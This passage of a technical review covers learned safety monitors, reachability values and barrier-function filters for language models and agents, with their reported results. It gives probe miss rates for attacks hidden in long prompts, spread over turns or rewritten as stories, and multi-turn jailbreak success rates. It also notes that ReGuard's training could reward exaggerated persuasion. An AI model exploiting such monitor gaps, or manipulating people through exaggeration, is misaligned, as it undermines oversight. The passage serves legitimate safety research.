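Suppose a response of ten tokens is harmless until the eighth makes it offensive, and nothing in the last two can take the insult back. The prefixes that end at tokens eight, nine and ten are then in the failure set. Training data can label the ten prefixes in several ways (the percentages are invented):

| Labelling rule | Tokens 1–4 | Tokens 5–7 | Token 8 | Tokens 9–10 |
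|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the text failed yet? | no | no | yes | yes |
| Is the whole response offensive? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Does the harm begin now or within three tokens? | no | yes | yes | no |
| How many continuations end badly? | 10% | 40% | 100% | 100% |

Only the first rule describes the failure set. *AERIC* uses the third rule for one of its three scores, to warn of the harm before it appears.

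The first rule needs labels for individual tokens, but *Kelp* (2025) notes that in practice only response-level labels are available. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) produced token labels by having a language model judge each sentence, then marking the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful ones. In 12,677 harmful responses to harmful prompts, this marked 46% of the sentences and 33% of the words. Response-level labels would also mark as unsafe the 54% of sentences that the model judged harmless.

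These labels describe words, but a failure set consists of states. The word "the" after an insult is labeled harmless, even though the text has already failed. Recovering the failure set requires marking the first harmful word and everything after it. *Kelp* encourages this pattern during training by penalizing any drop in estimated harm from one token to the next.

The second rule gives every hidden state in a response the label of the whole response. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in BarrierSteer, a method for steering hidden states with learned barrier functions. If 100 responses share an opening and 30 of them end badly, that opening appears in the data 30 times as unsafe and 70 times as safe. A classifier trained with the usual logarithmic loss minimizes that loss by scoring the opening 0.3, the chance that a response with this opening ends badly.

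BarrierSteer's loss produces a yes-or-no version of the same prediction. Take a single barrier $b$ and a state from which a fraction $q$ of the responses end badly. The average loss at that state is

$$(1-q)\max(0,-b) + \lambda q\max(0,\,b+\varepsilon),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for missing unsafe states and $\varepsilon$ is a small safety margin. Between $-\varepsilon$ and 0, the slope is $\lambda q - (1-q)$. The best value is therefore 0, just inside the safe set, if $q$ is below $1/(1+\lambda)$, and $-\varepsilon$ if $q$ is above it. With $\lambda = 1$, the boundary runs through the states from which half the responses end badly. The insult at token eight has no special role.

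The classifier learns to predict eventual failure for the particular model, prompts and decoding settings that produced the data. Because $q$ averages over the token choices of one policy, it doesn't exactly match any of the backward reachable tubes defined earlier, which depend on whether *some* or *every* choice of tokens leads to failure.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, object that response-level labels mark openings such as "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever they occur in an unsafe response. They estimate something like $q$ directly, by sampling 16 continuations of a prefix and averaging another classifier's scores for the finished texts. They also tried other ways of combining the scores, which resemble the different tubes. Taking the highest score marks a prefix as unsafe if *some* sampled continuation is harmful, and taking the lowest marks it only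 if *every* one is.

| Score used as the training target | Harmful responses stopped in time | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 95.1% | 6.8% |
| Average | 92.6% | 4.5% |
| Lowest | 82.5% | 4.1% |

"In time" means by the end of the sentence that the annotators marked as harmful. The harmless responses came from a test set chosen to resemble harmful ones.

Anthropic's probes also start from labels for whole exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for the opening towards 0.5. They therefore weight each token's loss by $e^{z}$, where $z$ is the probe's smoothed score before conversion to a probability. Within one exchange, a token with $z = -3$ then has about 1/400 of the weight of a token with $z = 3$, so the probe can give the opening a low score with little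 effect on the loss. This brings the learned region closer to the failure set, but the labels still don't specify where the harm begins. If an opening occurs only in harmful exchanges, the probe can flag it without increasing the loss.

### Inferring a constraint from safe behaviour

Another approach, *inverse constraint learning*, needs no labels. It starts from demonstrations by an expert who never fails and looks for states that the expert avoided even though they would have helped with the task. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that under idealized conditions this method recovers the backward reachable tube for the best possible controller, rather than the failure set.

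Their argument begins with the lemma that the rules "stay out of the failure set" and "stay out of the tube" permit exactly the same policies. An expert who never enters the failure set must also stay out of the tube, because failure is unavoidable from there. For example, drivers who never hit the wall are also never 30 m from it at 20 m/s. Conversely, staying out of the tube keeps the expert out of the failure set, which lies inside it. Observing any amount of safe behaviour therefore cannot establish which rule the expert had in mind.

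The theorem then compares the expert with a learner that has no constraints. Both choose partly at random, so the learner visits every state and the expert visits every state outside the tube. Let $\rho_L$ and $\rho_E$ be the densities of the states they visit. The best classifier for telling the two apart is

$$\hat c(x) = \log\frac{\rho_L(x)}{\rho_E(x)},$$

which is infinite exactly where the expert never goes, and that is the tube. The argument needs complete coverage, because a safe state that the expert happened not to visit would look forbidden too. Demonstrations of many different tasks make good coverage more likely.

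Qadri and colleagues tested this on a simulated car-like robot that had to get past a round obstacle despite disturbances. An agile version could adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 units, and a less agile one by up to 0.7. They inferred constraints from about 200 demonstrations and compared them with tubes computed on a grid of 8 million points. The inferred constraints resembled the tubes, and they attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space with few demonstrations. The less agile robot had the larger tube, while the agile robot's tube was almost the same as the obstacle. Earlier studies often used agile systems, which may be why their inferred constraints looked like the failure set.

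### Moving a constraint to another system

A tube depends on the dynamics, so a constraint inferred from one system can be wrong for another. Suppose the demonstrations come from cars that can brake at 5 m/s². The inferred constraint then requires 40 m of clearance at 20 m/s. A car that can brake at 10 m/s² needs only 20 m, so the constraint makes it too cautious.

A car with brakes of 2.5 m/s² needs 80 m to stop. If its planner looks far enough ahead to keep out of the inferred region for ever, the old constraint does no harm, because any plan that avoids the wall also avoids that region. (Qadri and colleagues conclude that moving a constraint from a moderately agile system to a less agile one makes the policy too cautious. But they also assume that the old tube lies inside the new one, and by the reasoning of their own lemma, the permitted policies then don't change.) However, a filter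 that checks only the current state would pass this car at 60 m, where the car can no longer stop.

For text, the equivalent of the brakes is whatever chooses the tokens: the model, its decoding settings and any filter. Suppose one model nearly always continues "Sure, here's how" with harmful instructions, while another often breaks off and refuses. A predictor of eventual failure trained on the first model will interrupt the second too often, and one trained on the second will interrupt the first too late. In an experiment consistent with this, Kavumba and colleagues trained the same filter on continuations written by different models and tested it on the same responses. The filter stopped 93.8% of the harmful responses in time when trained on continuations from Llama 3 8B, but only 85.9% when trained on continuations from Qwen2.5 7B.

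A controller that can end the text after any prefix is like the agile robot. If stopping is harmless, its tube equals the failure set, so ideal demonstrations from it would reveal the failure set. This doesn't hold for response-level labels, because the model that produced the data kept writing.

Qadri and colleagues suggest removing the dependence on one system by inferring constraints under many different dynamics and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. Every exact tube contains the failure set, so their intersection does too. But an intersection of learned constraints omits a harmful state if any one of the constraints omits it.

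### Probes in deployed systems

Since 2025, several laboratories have described probes in or near deployment. OpenAI runs probes on two of its GPT-5.6 models that can stop an unsafe answer during generation. It reports that the cyber safeguards on one of these models, Sol, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but also cause friction for harmless users.

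Cunningham and colleagues ran a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic for a month, in a trial deployment. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05%. The larger classifier therefore cleared more than 99% of the probe's alarms, which is acceptable for a first stage that only decides what to check more closely. The probe would put far too much ordinary text in the failure set if it were used alone as the margin function, with the same threshold.

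Kramár and colleagues, whose findings Google used in deploying probes for Gemini, give the most detailed error rates. Their probes score users' prompts, not partial replies. The table compares a simple probe that averages over all tokens, the more elaborate probe they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions to classify the text:

| | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
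| False alarms: ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: harmless conversations about security | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Missed: short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed: attacks inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed: attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed: attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe fails on long prompts because a few harmful tokens hardly change an average over hundreds of thousands. The selected probe takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute the signal. Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. Even so, the selected probe missed twice as many of the rewritten attacks as the text-based classifier did.

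## Learned reachability values tested on text and agents

A camera image or a web page doesn't come with a short list of state variables like the car's distance and speed. Researchers, starting with robots, have therefore trained neural networks to compress such inputs into a vector of numbers, called a *latent state*, and then to learn a safety value function on that vector.

### A robot that must not spill

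In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted a robot arm to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. Nobody has a usable formula for how a soft bag and loose sweets move, so they used 1,300 recorded attempts to train a *world model*, a network that predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. They labelled the images that showed a spill and trained a classifier on those labels to provide the margin function. They then used the discounted recursion to train the value function on attempts generated by the world model, so the robot didn't have to spill anything more.

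The filter passes an action if the predicted next latent state has a value above a small threshold, and otherwise substitutes the action it estimates to be safest. Nakamura and colleagues tested it on a deliberately bad controller trained on demonstrations with a sealed bag. The filter reduced the number of runs with spills from 11 out of 15 to 4, and three of those four runs spilled a single Skittle.

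In a simulation, the arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. In one failed attempt, the classifier flagged only step 28, the last one, when the red blocks had fallen. The value function had already turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. In a simulated car problem with a known exact solution, the value learned from images disagreed with the grid solution on 2.4% of states.

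Gaps in the world model can make the filter too cautious or too permissive. When the car's training data contained no right turns, the filter treated states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. When the robot was tested on bags of M&M's, which are stiffer, the filter failed to prevent spills with two of the three varieties. Nakamura and colleagues say their implementation has no formal assurances, because errors in the world model, the classifier and the value function can combine. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) still describes this as a difficulty, because a certificate for the latent state doesn't automatically hold for the real system.

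### Editing hidden states to raise a reward

For language models, the hidden state is a ready-made latent state. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, trained a small network to predict, from a hidden state, the reward that the finished response would earn. Their method, RE-Control, then edits the hidden state $z$ during generation by taking a few small steps uphill on the predicted reward:

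$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\nabla V(z).$$

The step size $\eta$ and the number of steps limit how far the edited vector moves from the original, so the text stays fluent. Training takes a lot of data. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) points out that RE-Control collected its training data from 349,000 prompts.

RE-Control uses control theory but not reachability, because its value is an expected reward rather than a smallest margin. The average can therefore hide a small chance of a very bad response. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) keeps RE-Control's value network and editing method, and adds training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

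### BRT-Align, step by step

Karnik and Bansal describe their method, BRT-Align, as the first application of reachability analysis to the safety of language models. It uses the last token's vector at layer 20 as the state and assumes greedy decoding. It works as follows:

1. Let the model respond to prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset covering 14 categories of harm, and record the vector for every token.
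2. After each token, run a classifier for offensive language on the text so far. The margin is 0.5 minus the classifier's probability that the text is offensive.
3. Train a small network to predict the future margin from a single vector.
4. During generation, raise an alarm if the predicted value is zero or less.
5. To steer as well as monitor, sample random vectors $\epsilon$ of limited length whenever the value is at or below a threshold, add the one with the highest $V(z + \epsilon)$, and continue.

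They train the value in two ways. Suppose the margins after four tokens are 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. The simpler method labels every token with the final margin, 0.1. The other uses the discounted recursion, which without the discount would label the first three tokens −0.2. The two methods can disagree because the classifier rescores the whole text after each token, so polite words after an insult can bring the margin back above zero. The discount factor is 0.99. Since margins here lie between −0.5 and 0.5, a sudden drop from the best margin to the worst would make the exact discounted value negative up to 68 tokens before the drop, which is enough warning for short replies.

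On Llama2-7b, the recursive version flagged 98% of unsafe responses and passed 75% of safe ones. The version with final labels flagged 96% and passed 84%. Some of the recursive version's extra false alarms may result from the scoring, because Karnik and Bansal count a response as unsafe only if its *final* margin is negative. An alarm on the four-token example would therefore count as false, even though the text entered the failure set.

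A monitor that passes 75% of safe responses interrupts a lot of harmless text. Across the three test datasets (BeaverTails, RealToxicity and UltraSafety), the classifier rated about 10% of Llama2-7b's responses as unsafe. At that rate, the monitor would raise just under 100 correct alarms and about 225 false ones per 1,000 responses.

The monitor raises its first alarm early, on average between the 7th and 12th token, depending on the model. Karnik and Bansal's table gives the alarm's position in the response, not its distance from the first offensive word, so it doesn't establish their claim that the monitor anticipates harmful completions by 7 to 10 tokens. A monitor that raised an alarm at the first token of every response would do even better on this measure.

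### Results of steering

For the steering test, Karnik and Bansal selected prompts whose unsteered responses were unsafe. The middle three columns show how many of these responses became safe, averaged over five training runs. The last column covers all prompts and comes from a single run.

| Model | RE-Control | BRT-Align, final labels | BRT-Align, recursion | Unsafe share of all responses, before and after recursive BRT-Align |
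|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 33% | 85% | 85% | 8.0% → 3.2% |
| Llama2-7b | 48% | 71% | 73% | 9.9% → 4.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 38% | 67% | 69% | 7.5% → 3.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 17% | 29% | 54% | 3.9% → 3.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 61% | 67% | 1.9% → 1.7% |

The last column shows weaker results than the others. If steering repairs two thirds of gpt-oss-20b's unsafe responses, the unsafe share should fall from 1.9% to about 0.6%, but it falls only to 1.7%. Most likely, steering also turned about 1% of all responses from safe to unsafe. The same calculation gives 1% to 2% for the other four models. These estimates are rough because they combine averages from different runs, but the explanation is plausible because false alarms give the filter many chances to disturb harmless text.

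The comparison with RE-Control provides little evidence about reachability. In this experiment, RE-Control and the simpler version of BRT-Align both learned to predict the final margin. On Llama2-7b, RE-Control's monitor caught practically no unsafe responses, while the simpler version of BRT-Align caught 96%. With the same target, a difference that large must come from how the networks learned it. Comparing BRT-Align's two versions is more informative. The recursion helped a lot on Falcon-7B but only slightly, if at all, on the other models.

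Steering also made the responses less relevant to their prompts. Karnik and Bansal measure coherence by the cosine similarity between vectors for the prompt and the response. On Llama2-7b, coherence was 0.52 with the recursive version and 0.60 with RE-Control. On Ministral-8B, it was 0.42 with the recursive version and 0.56 with RE-Control. In one example, the unsteered model produced a request to imagine being a child who has been raped, while the steered model produced a question about how you would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

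The perturbations are large, which makes such derailments less surprising. The maximum length Karnik and Bansal chose for Qwen2-1.5B was 100, while the longest vector at that layer has length 80. For Falcon-7B it was 120, against 117.5. They nonetheless describe the filter as perturbing the vectors minimally. Random search needs long perturbations because the space has so many dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 120 typically extends only about 2 units along the direction that raises the value fastest, or any other chosen direction. Keeping the best of many samples improves this by a small factor, and most of the remaining length just disturbs the text. Derailing a rude reply may be enough to make it inoffensive, so an obvious control would be to add random vectors of the same length without using the value function. Karnik and Bansal don't report this test.

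### What the value function leaves out

Karnik and Bansal define their tube as the states from which failure occurs whatever the controller does, but the value they learn is the smallest margin that will occur if nobody intervenes. A negative value therefore means that this model will produce offensive text if left alone, though intervention might still prevent it. In the car example, the corresponding tube for a driver who never brakes contains every state in which the car is moving, so a filter based on it would brake as soon as the car moved.

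The uncontrolled value suits a monitor, which has to predict what the model will do on its own. Using it for steering amounts to one step of *policy improvement*, the standard technique of evaluating a policy and then choosing the action that looks best under that evaluation. If the value were exact and "no change" were always a candidate, the chosen vector would have at least as high a value as the original. The worst future margin would then be at least as good as without steering, and later interventions could not lower it.

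But improvement doesn't guarantee safety. Suppose one perturbation leads to a value of −0.1 and another to −0.2, but a further intervention could make the text safe only after the second. The filter picks the first because its value function doesn't account for further interventions.

The value isn't exact either, and picking the maximum tends to select overestimates. Suppose 100 candidates all have a true value of −0.2, and the network's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest score will then average about +0.3. The errors may well be larger than usual here, because the network learned from vectors the model produced itself, and the perturbed vectors are generally unlike any of those.

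Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, avoid unnatural vectors by choosing among tokens. Their value is the probability that the unmodified model, sampling as usual, will finish the response safely. The filter removes every token whose value is below a threshold $c$ and rescales the remaining probabilities. With $c = 0.4$, it works like this:

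| Next token | Model's probability | Chance of a safe finish | Filtered probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.2 | 0% |
| B | 30% | 0.9 | 75% |
| C | 10% | 0.5 | 25% |

If the model generates freely after this token, filtering raises the chance of a safe response from 44% to 80%. Einbinder and colleagues prove that filtering at every token never lowers the chance of a safe response. They also bound the harm to good responses. If the model responds safely to a prompt with probability $p$, the share of its safe responses that the filter disturbs is at most

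$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p},$$

which is 3.5% for $p = 0.95$ and $c = 0.4$.

With exact values, their filter would allow no unsafe responses, provided the prompt has a value of at least $c$. The value of a prefix is the average of the values after each possible next token, so if the prefix passes, at least one token does too. A finished response has a value of 0 or 1, so any that passes is safe. This argument fails under greedy decoding, because the value then describes only one continuation. It also fails when a network estimates the values, because overestimating the value of a single token can let an unsafe response through. Einbinder and colleagues recalibrate the threshold on held-out safe responses, which restores the limit on unnecessary interventions but not the guarantee against unsafe responses.

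### Using one classifier to define failure and measure success

Karnik and Bansal use the same offensiveness classifier to define the failure set and to decide whether steering worked. If steering leads to offensive text that the classifier labels inoffensive, it counts as a success. A search for high values is likely to find such text, because the value function predicts the classifier's score.

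The classifier, trained on tweets, also covers only a small part of what people mean by harm. It could rate polite instructions for making a poison as safe. UltraSafety contains 3,000 harmful instructions written to get around a model's safeguards, yet the classifier rated at least 85% of each model's unsteered responses as safe. Some of those responses may have been refusals or nonsense, but others were probably harmful without being rude. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that they tested only offensive language and say the method would work with other classifiers.

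They also chose the threshold and the perturbation length using results on the BeaverTails test set, one of the three datasets in the averages, so the results on that dataset are likely to be somewhat optimistic. A second classifier or human raters would have been a better check on all three datasets.

### Learning from crashes and budgets

Pandya and colleagues compute the margin from what happens in the world instead of using a text classifier. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that takes a text description of the situation as input. They fine-tune it so that its score for each possible next token estimates the safety value after choosing that token. The highest-scoring tokens form the fallback action, and the sign of the score serves as the monitor. To prevent gibberish, training considers only the tokens that make up 90% of the original model's probability.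 The discount applies per physical step, not per token.

In the driving test, a simulated car moves at a constant 10 m/s past two obstacles. Every half second the model picks a letter for left, straight or right. The margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. In the results below, each system steers the whole way:

| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same training method, given exact position and heading | 85.2% | 13.2% |
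| ReGuard, given text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Llama-1B, trained on a language model's judgments of each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Training on outcomes helped, but using text instead of exact coordinates lowered performance by 8 percentage points. The same 1-billion-parameter model did much worse when a language model judged whether each action was safe. It reached 81.9% when trained on the correct actions instead, so its size was not the main problem.

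### The monitor and its own fallback

Pandya and colleagues looked at actions that ended in failure even though ReGuard's fallback took over afterwards. ReGuard's monitor had flagged only 56% of these actions (a true-negative rate of 0.56, where "positive" means safe) and approved the rest. It approved 99% of the actions that the fallback could recover from.

The monitor's estimates agree closely with those of the system that has exact coordinates (an F1 score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the monitor is good at recognizing states from which a very good driver could recover. But ReGuard's fallback drives less well, and Pandya and colleagues observe that the value function overestimates the fallback's ability to recover. A safety filter's guarantee depends on testing its own fallback, which this monitor doesn't do reliably. Training a second value function for the finished fallback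 policy, with no maximum over actions, would address this mismatch.

The true-negative rate can't be judged alone, however, because a monitor that rejected every action would score 1.00. GPT-5 scored 0.92 but approved only 2% of the safe actions.

Pandya and colleagues also tested ReGuard, which they had trained only once, with three Llama models as the driving models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. It gave the highest success rate with each of them. They compared it with a monitor in the style of LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier, which they trained to recognize actions that cause a crash in the next step. This is the stop-only guardrail mentioned earlier, which had the lowest failure rate only because its alarms ended the simulation before the crash. The simulated car has no brakes, so in a real version of this task the crash would still have happened. The success rate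 with this monitor was no better than with no guardrail.

Giving the LlamaGuard-style monitor a good fallback didn't help much either, because its alarm came too late. The car covers 5 m in half a second and has a turning radius of 12 m, so over that distance it can move only

$$12\,(1 - \cos(5/12)) \approx 1 \text{ m}$$

to the side. That isn't enough to avoid an obstacle that extends 2 m to either side of the car's path.

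### Eight shopping carts and a stubborn driver

The shopping test used the \$50 budget and five-removal limit described earlier. ReGuard succeeded on seven of eight starting carts (87.5%), as did GPT-4o without extra training. The Llama models without extra training succeeded on four or five. With only eight carts, the 95% confidence interval for ReGuard's success rate runs from about 47% to nearly 100%, so the test can't rank the systems reliably.

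In one cart, failure became unavoidable before the budget check. The cart held seven items, priced at \$68.50, \$23.95, \$14.47, \$34.00, \$209.99, \$101.99 and \$16.99, and Llama with 8 billion parameters removed items in that order. After two removals, it could still have finished with two items costing \$48.47. Its third removal, the \$14.47 item, made the budget impossible to meet, because the two cheapest items left cost \$50.99 together. Llama still had two removals to make. ReGuard kept two items costing \$40.94.

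In the third test, a larger Llama model played a driver, and ReGuard could influence the car only by sending that driver written advice. When ReGuard gave advice only if the driver's intended action looked unsafe, the success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver that ignored advice unless it sounded urgent, the success rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, and the car still failed in 57.1% of runs. ReGuard intervened at well over half of all steps in both cases.

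These figures measure persuasion more than judgment, because the system computed the correct steering action using exact coordinates and gave it to ReGuard in the prompt. For the stubborn driver, the prompt also included the fact that only urgent advice would work. ReGuard learned to mention danger and write the direction in capitals. The training rewards whatever wording gets the driver to comply, so it could also reward exaggeration.

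### Later work and stronger models

The conference version of ReGuard's paper, published in July 2026, has the same models and results as the 2025 preprint. It calls the driving task "a standard toy problem". GPT-4o and GPT-5 are now far behind the strongest models, so their scores are a poor guide to what a current model would do without a guardrail. The largest model in the BRT-Align experiments has 20 billion parameters, and there are no published results for either method on a leading 2026 model.

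Pandya and colleagues note that ReGuard needs a simulator and enforces one fixed safety rule. Other researchers have worked on these limitations. In robotics, *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains a single filter that accepts the rule as a sentence. It performs about as well as filters trained for one rule each, but gives no guarantee and does worse on unfamiliar rules. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) replaces the simulator with an agent's logs. It uses the logs to build a finite model of the agent's tools and bound the probability of an irreversible action, such as deleting a database, before the task ends. Its filter was built from a scripted agent's logs, and the tests also included three open-weight language models.

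The broadest test so far is *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which studied guardrails that use a world model to predict an action's consequences before the agent takes it. Across seven models and two environments, relying more heavily on prediction didn't steadily improve safety. It could also reduce the number of completed tasks, and it made the agents much more expensive to run. Some of the safety gains remained even when Zhao and colleagues corrupted the predictions, so accurate prediction can't explain those gains. Agents also committed violations after some predictions that were locally correct. BRT-Align and ReGuard learn a value instead of describing the future, but researchers could test them the same way, by scrambling the value function and measuring how much of the improvement remains.

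## Barrier functions applied to tokens, layers and hidden states

A barrier function limits how fast a system may approach the boundary of its safe set. In language models, researchers have applied this limit from one token to the next, from one conversation turn to the next, and from one network layer to the next. They have also used barriers to edit hidden states.

### Filtering the next token

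Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, take the prefix $x$ as the state and filter the distribution over next tokens. Their filter keeps a token $t$ only if

$$h(x \oplus t) \ge \gamma\, h(x), \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1,$$

where $x \oplus t$ is the prefix with $t$ appended. This is the discrete-time barrier condition with $\alpha(h) = (1-\gamma)h$. The filter sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest. If the current score is 0.6, it works like this (the numbers are invented):

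| Next token | Model's probability | Score afterwards | With $\gamma = 0$ | With $\gamma = 0.5$ | With $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | −0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 0.2 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 15% | 0.5 | 30% | 75% | 0% |
| D | 5% | 0.7 | 10% | 25% | 100% |

With $\gamma = 0$, the filter is a plain blocklist that removes only tokens that would make the text fail immediately. Raising $\gamma$ to 1 makes it remove every token that would lower the score.

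Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, prove that rescaling is the smallest possible change to the distribution, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Let $p$ be the total probability of the allowed tokens and $P_A$ the rescaled distribution. Any distribution $Q$ over the allowed tokens then satisfies

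$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = D(Q\,\|\,P_A) - \ln p.$$

The last term is the same for every $Q$, and the first is zero only if $Q = P_A$.

The filter makes the smallest change at each token, but not over the text as a whole. Suppose a model starts a text with word A 90% of the time and word B 10% of the time, and both words pass the filter. Only 1% of the continuations after A are acceptable, while all of those after B are. The filter still lets the model start with A 90% of the time, and then has to override it heavily. If we instead generated whole texts and discarded the unacceptable ones, only about 8% of the remaining texts would start with A.

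### Does the barrier improve on a blocklist?

In both papers, the goal is positive text. The score is a sentiment classifier's rating for "positive" minus the larger of its ratings for "neutral" and "negative". Llama 3 8B writes 30 tokens. The filter checks candidate tokens from most to least probable until it finds 30 acceptable ones, then samples from those.

In the 2024 experiment, Miyaoka and Inoue generated 100 continuations of a single sentence. The blocklist rejected an average of 210 tokens per continuation, compared with 138 for $\gamma = 0.2$ and 162 for $\gamma = 0.7$. The stricter rules rejected fewer tokens, probably because they kept the text further from the boundary, so fewer of the likely tokens were unacceptable.

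The 2025 experiment used the first five tokens of 50 Reddit posts, chosen because the unfiltered model continued them in a way that was not positive. Another language model rated the results:

| Filter | Tokens rejected per text | Naturalness | Positivity | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| $\gamma = 0$ (blocklist) | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| $\gamma = 0.2$ | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.135 |
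| $\gamma = 0.4$ | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| $\gamma = 0.6$ | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.135 |
| $\gamma = 0.8$ | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| $\gamma = 1$ | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

Filtering made the text more positive, but from 0 to 0.8 the value of $\gamma$ made little difference to positivity. The number of rejected tokens followed no trend either, so the 2024 finding that the barrier intervenes less than a blocklist doesn't hold up well. (The 2025 paper's text calls $\gamma = 1$ the blocklist, but by its own rule the blocklist is $\gamma = 0$.)

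This is partly because the filter guarantees only that, after $n$ tokens, the score is at least $\gamma^n$ times its starting value. With $\gamma = 0.2$, a score of 0.6 may fall to 0.12, then 0.024, then 0.005, so after three tokens the barrier permits almost everything that a blocklist permits. To guarantee that a third of the starting score remains after 1,000 tokens, $\gamma$ would have to be about 0.999. That is close to $\gamma = 1$, where the score may never fall. At that setting, one of the sample texts ended in a string of cheerful hashtags.

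The function $h$ is a barrier function only if every acceptable prefix has at least one acceptable next token. Miyaoka and Inoue don't prove that this holds, and training a classifier on complete texts doesn't guarantee it. But if ending the text leaves the score unchanged, the end-of-text token always passes, so the filter never rejects every token, though the text might end in the middle of a sentence.

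Scoring unfinished text also makes the filter reject sentences that start negatively but end positively. Miyaoka and Inoue give the example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" To address this, they sample candidate blocks of three tokens and apply the condition only at the end of each block. They compared this with a method that draws $K$ blocks and takes the best one, even if its score is negative. With $K = 2$, that method produced non-positive text in 30% of cases, and the barrier version in none. With $K = 5$, neither produced any. Three tokens are still too few to get from "clumsy" to "aspirations", and longer blocks would make acceptable candidates harder to find.

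### A barrier for whole conversations

A conversation can drift towards harm over several turns even though no single message looks harmful. Hanjiang Hu, Alexander Robey and Changliu Liu designed a neural barrier function for such conversations. It compares a vector representing the conversation so far with a learned boundary. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) tested the barrier function on Llama-3.1-8B with 120 harmful requests and seven kinds of multi-turn attack.

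On average, the barrier reduced the attacks' success rate from 74.9% to 50.6%, but the reduction varied by attack. The success rate of one kind of attack fell from 86.7% to 7.5%, while that of another fell only from 98.3% to 87.4%. The effort an attacker needed for each success rose 31-fold in the first case and by about 10% in the second. The model also answered fewer harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts in full, 87.5% compared with 93.0% without the barrier.

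Miah and colleagues conclude that the barrier transfers to some styles of attack but not others. Control theory gives a reason to expect this. When one step is a whole turn, the user is the disturbance, and the barrier condition has to hold for every message the user might send next, but a boundary fitted to recorded conversations is fitted only to the messages in them. However, Miah and colleagues were comparing the barrier with their own defence, which writes out an assessment of the user's intentions before each reply and had an average attack success rate of 14.5% in the same test.

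### Steering the first token through the layers

The token filter acts after the model has computed its probabilities. Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, act while it is computing them. They treat depth as continuous time, so that the vectors $y_1, \dots, y_k$ of all $k$ tokens move as they pass through the layers. Normalization keeps each vector on an ellipsoid. All vectors except the first move as attention and the small networks dictate, and the controller steers the first:

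$$\dot y_1 = u.$$

The control $u$ must point along the ellipsoid. It resembles a fixed safety instruction placed before a prompt, except that it is a single vector and the controller changes it from layer to layer.

A classifier $s$ takes the last token's vector and scores the toxicity of the sentence that would result from adding the token it predicts. With a threshold $\tau$, the candidate barrier is

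$$h = \tau - s(y_k).$$

The control affects $h$ only indirectly. It moves the first vector, attention passes that change on to the velocity of the last vector, and the last vector's motion changes the score. As with braking and the car's distance from the wall, the relative degree is two, so Silvestre and colleagues stack two conditions:

$$\psi = \dot h + \alpha(h), \qquad \dot\psi \ge -\alpha_1(\psi).$$

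The control's contribution to $\dot\psi$ is

$$-\nabla s(y_k) \cdot J u,$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how the last vector's velocity responds to a small change in the first vector. The controller can raise $\psi$ as fast as it needs to if $\nabla s$ is not zero, so that some direction reduces toxicity, and if $J$ can produce a push in every direction. Where $\nabla s$ is zero, Silvestre and colleagues require the state to be well inside the safe set, and they choose $\alpha_1$ steep enough that the condition holds there without any control.

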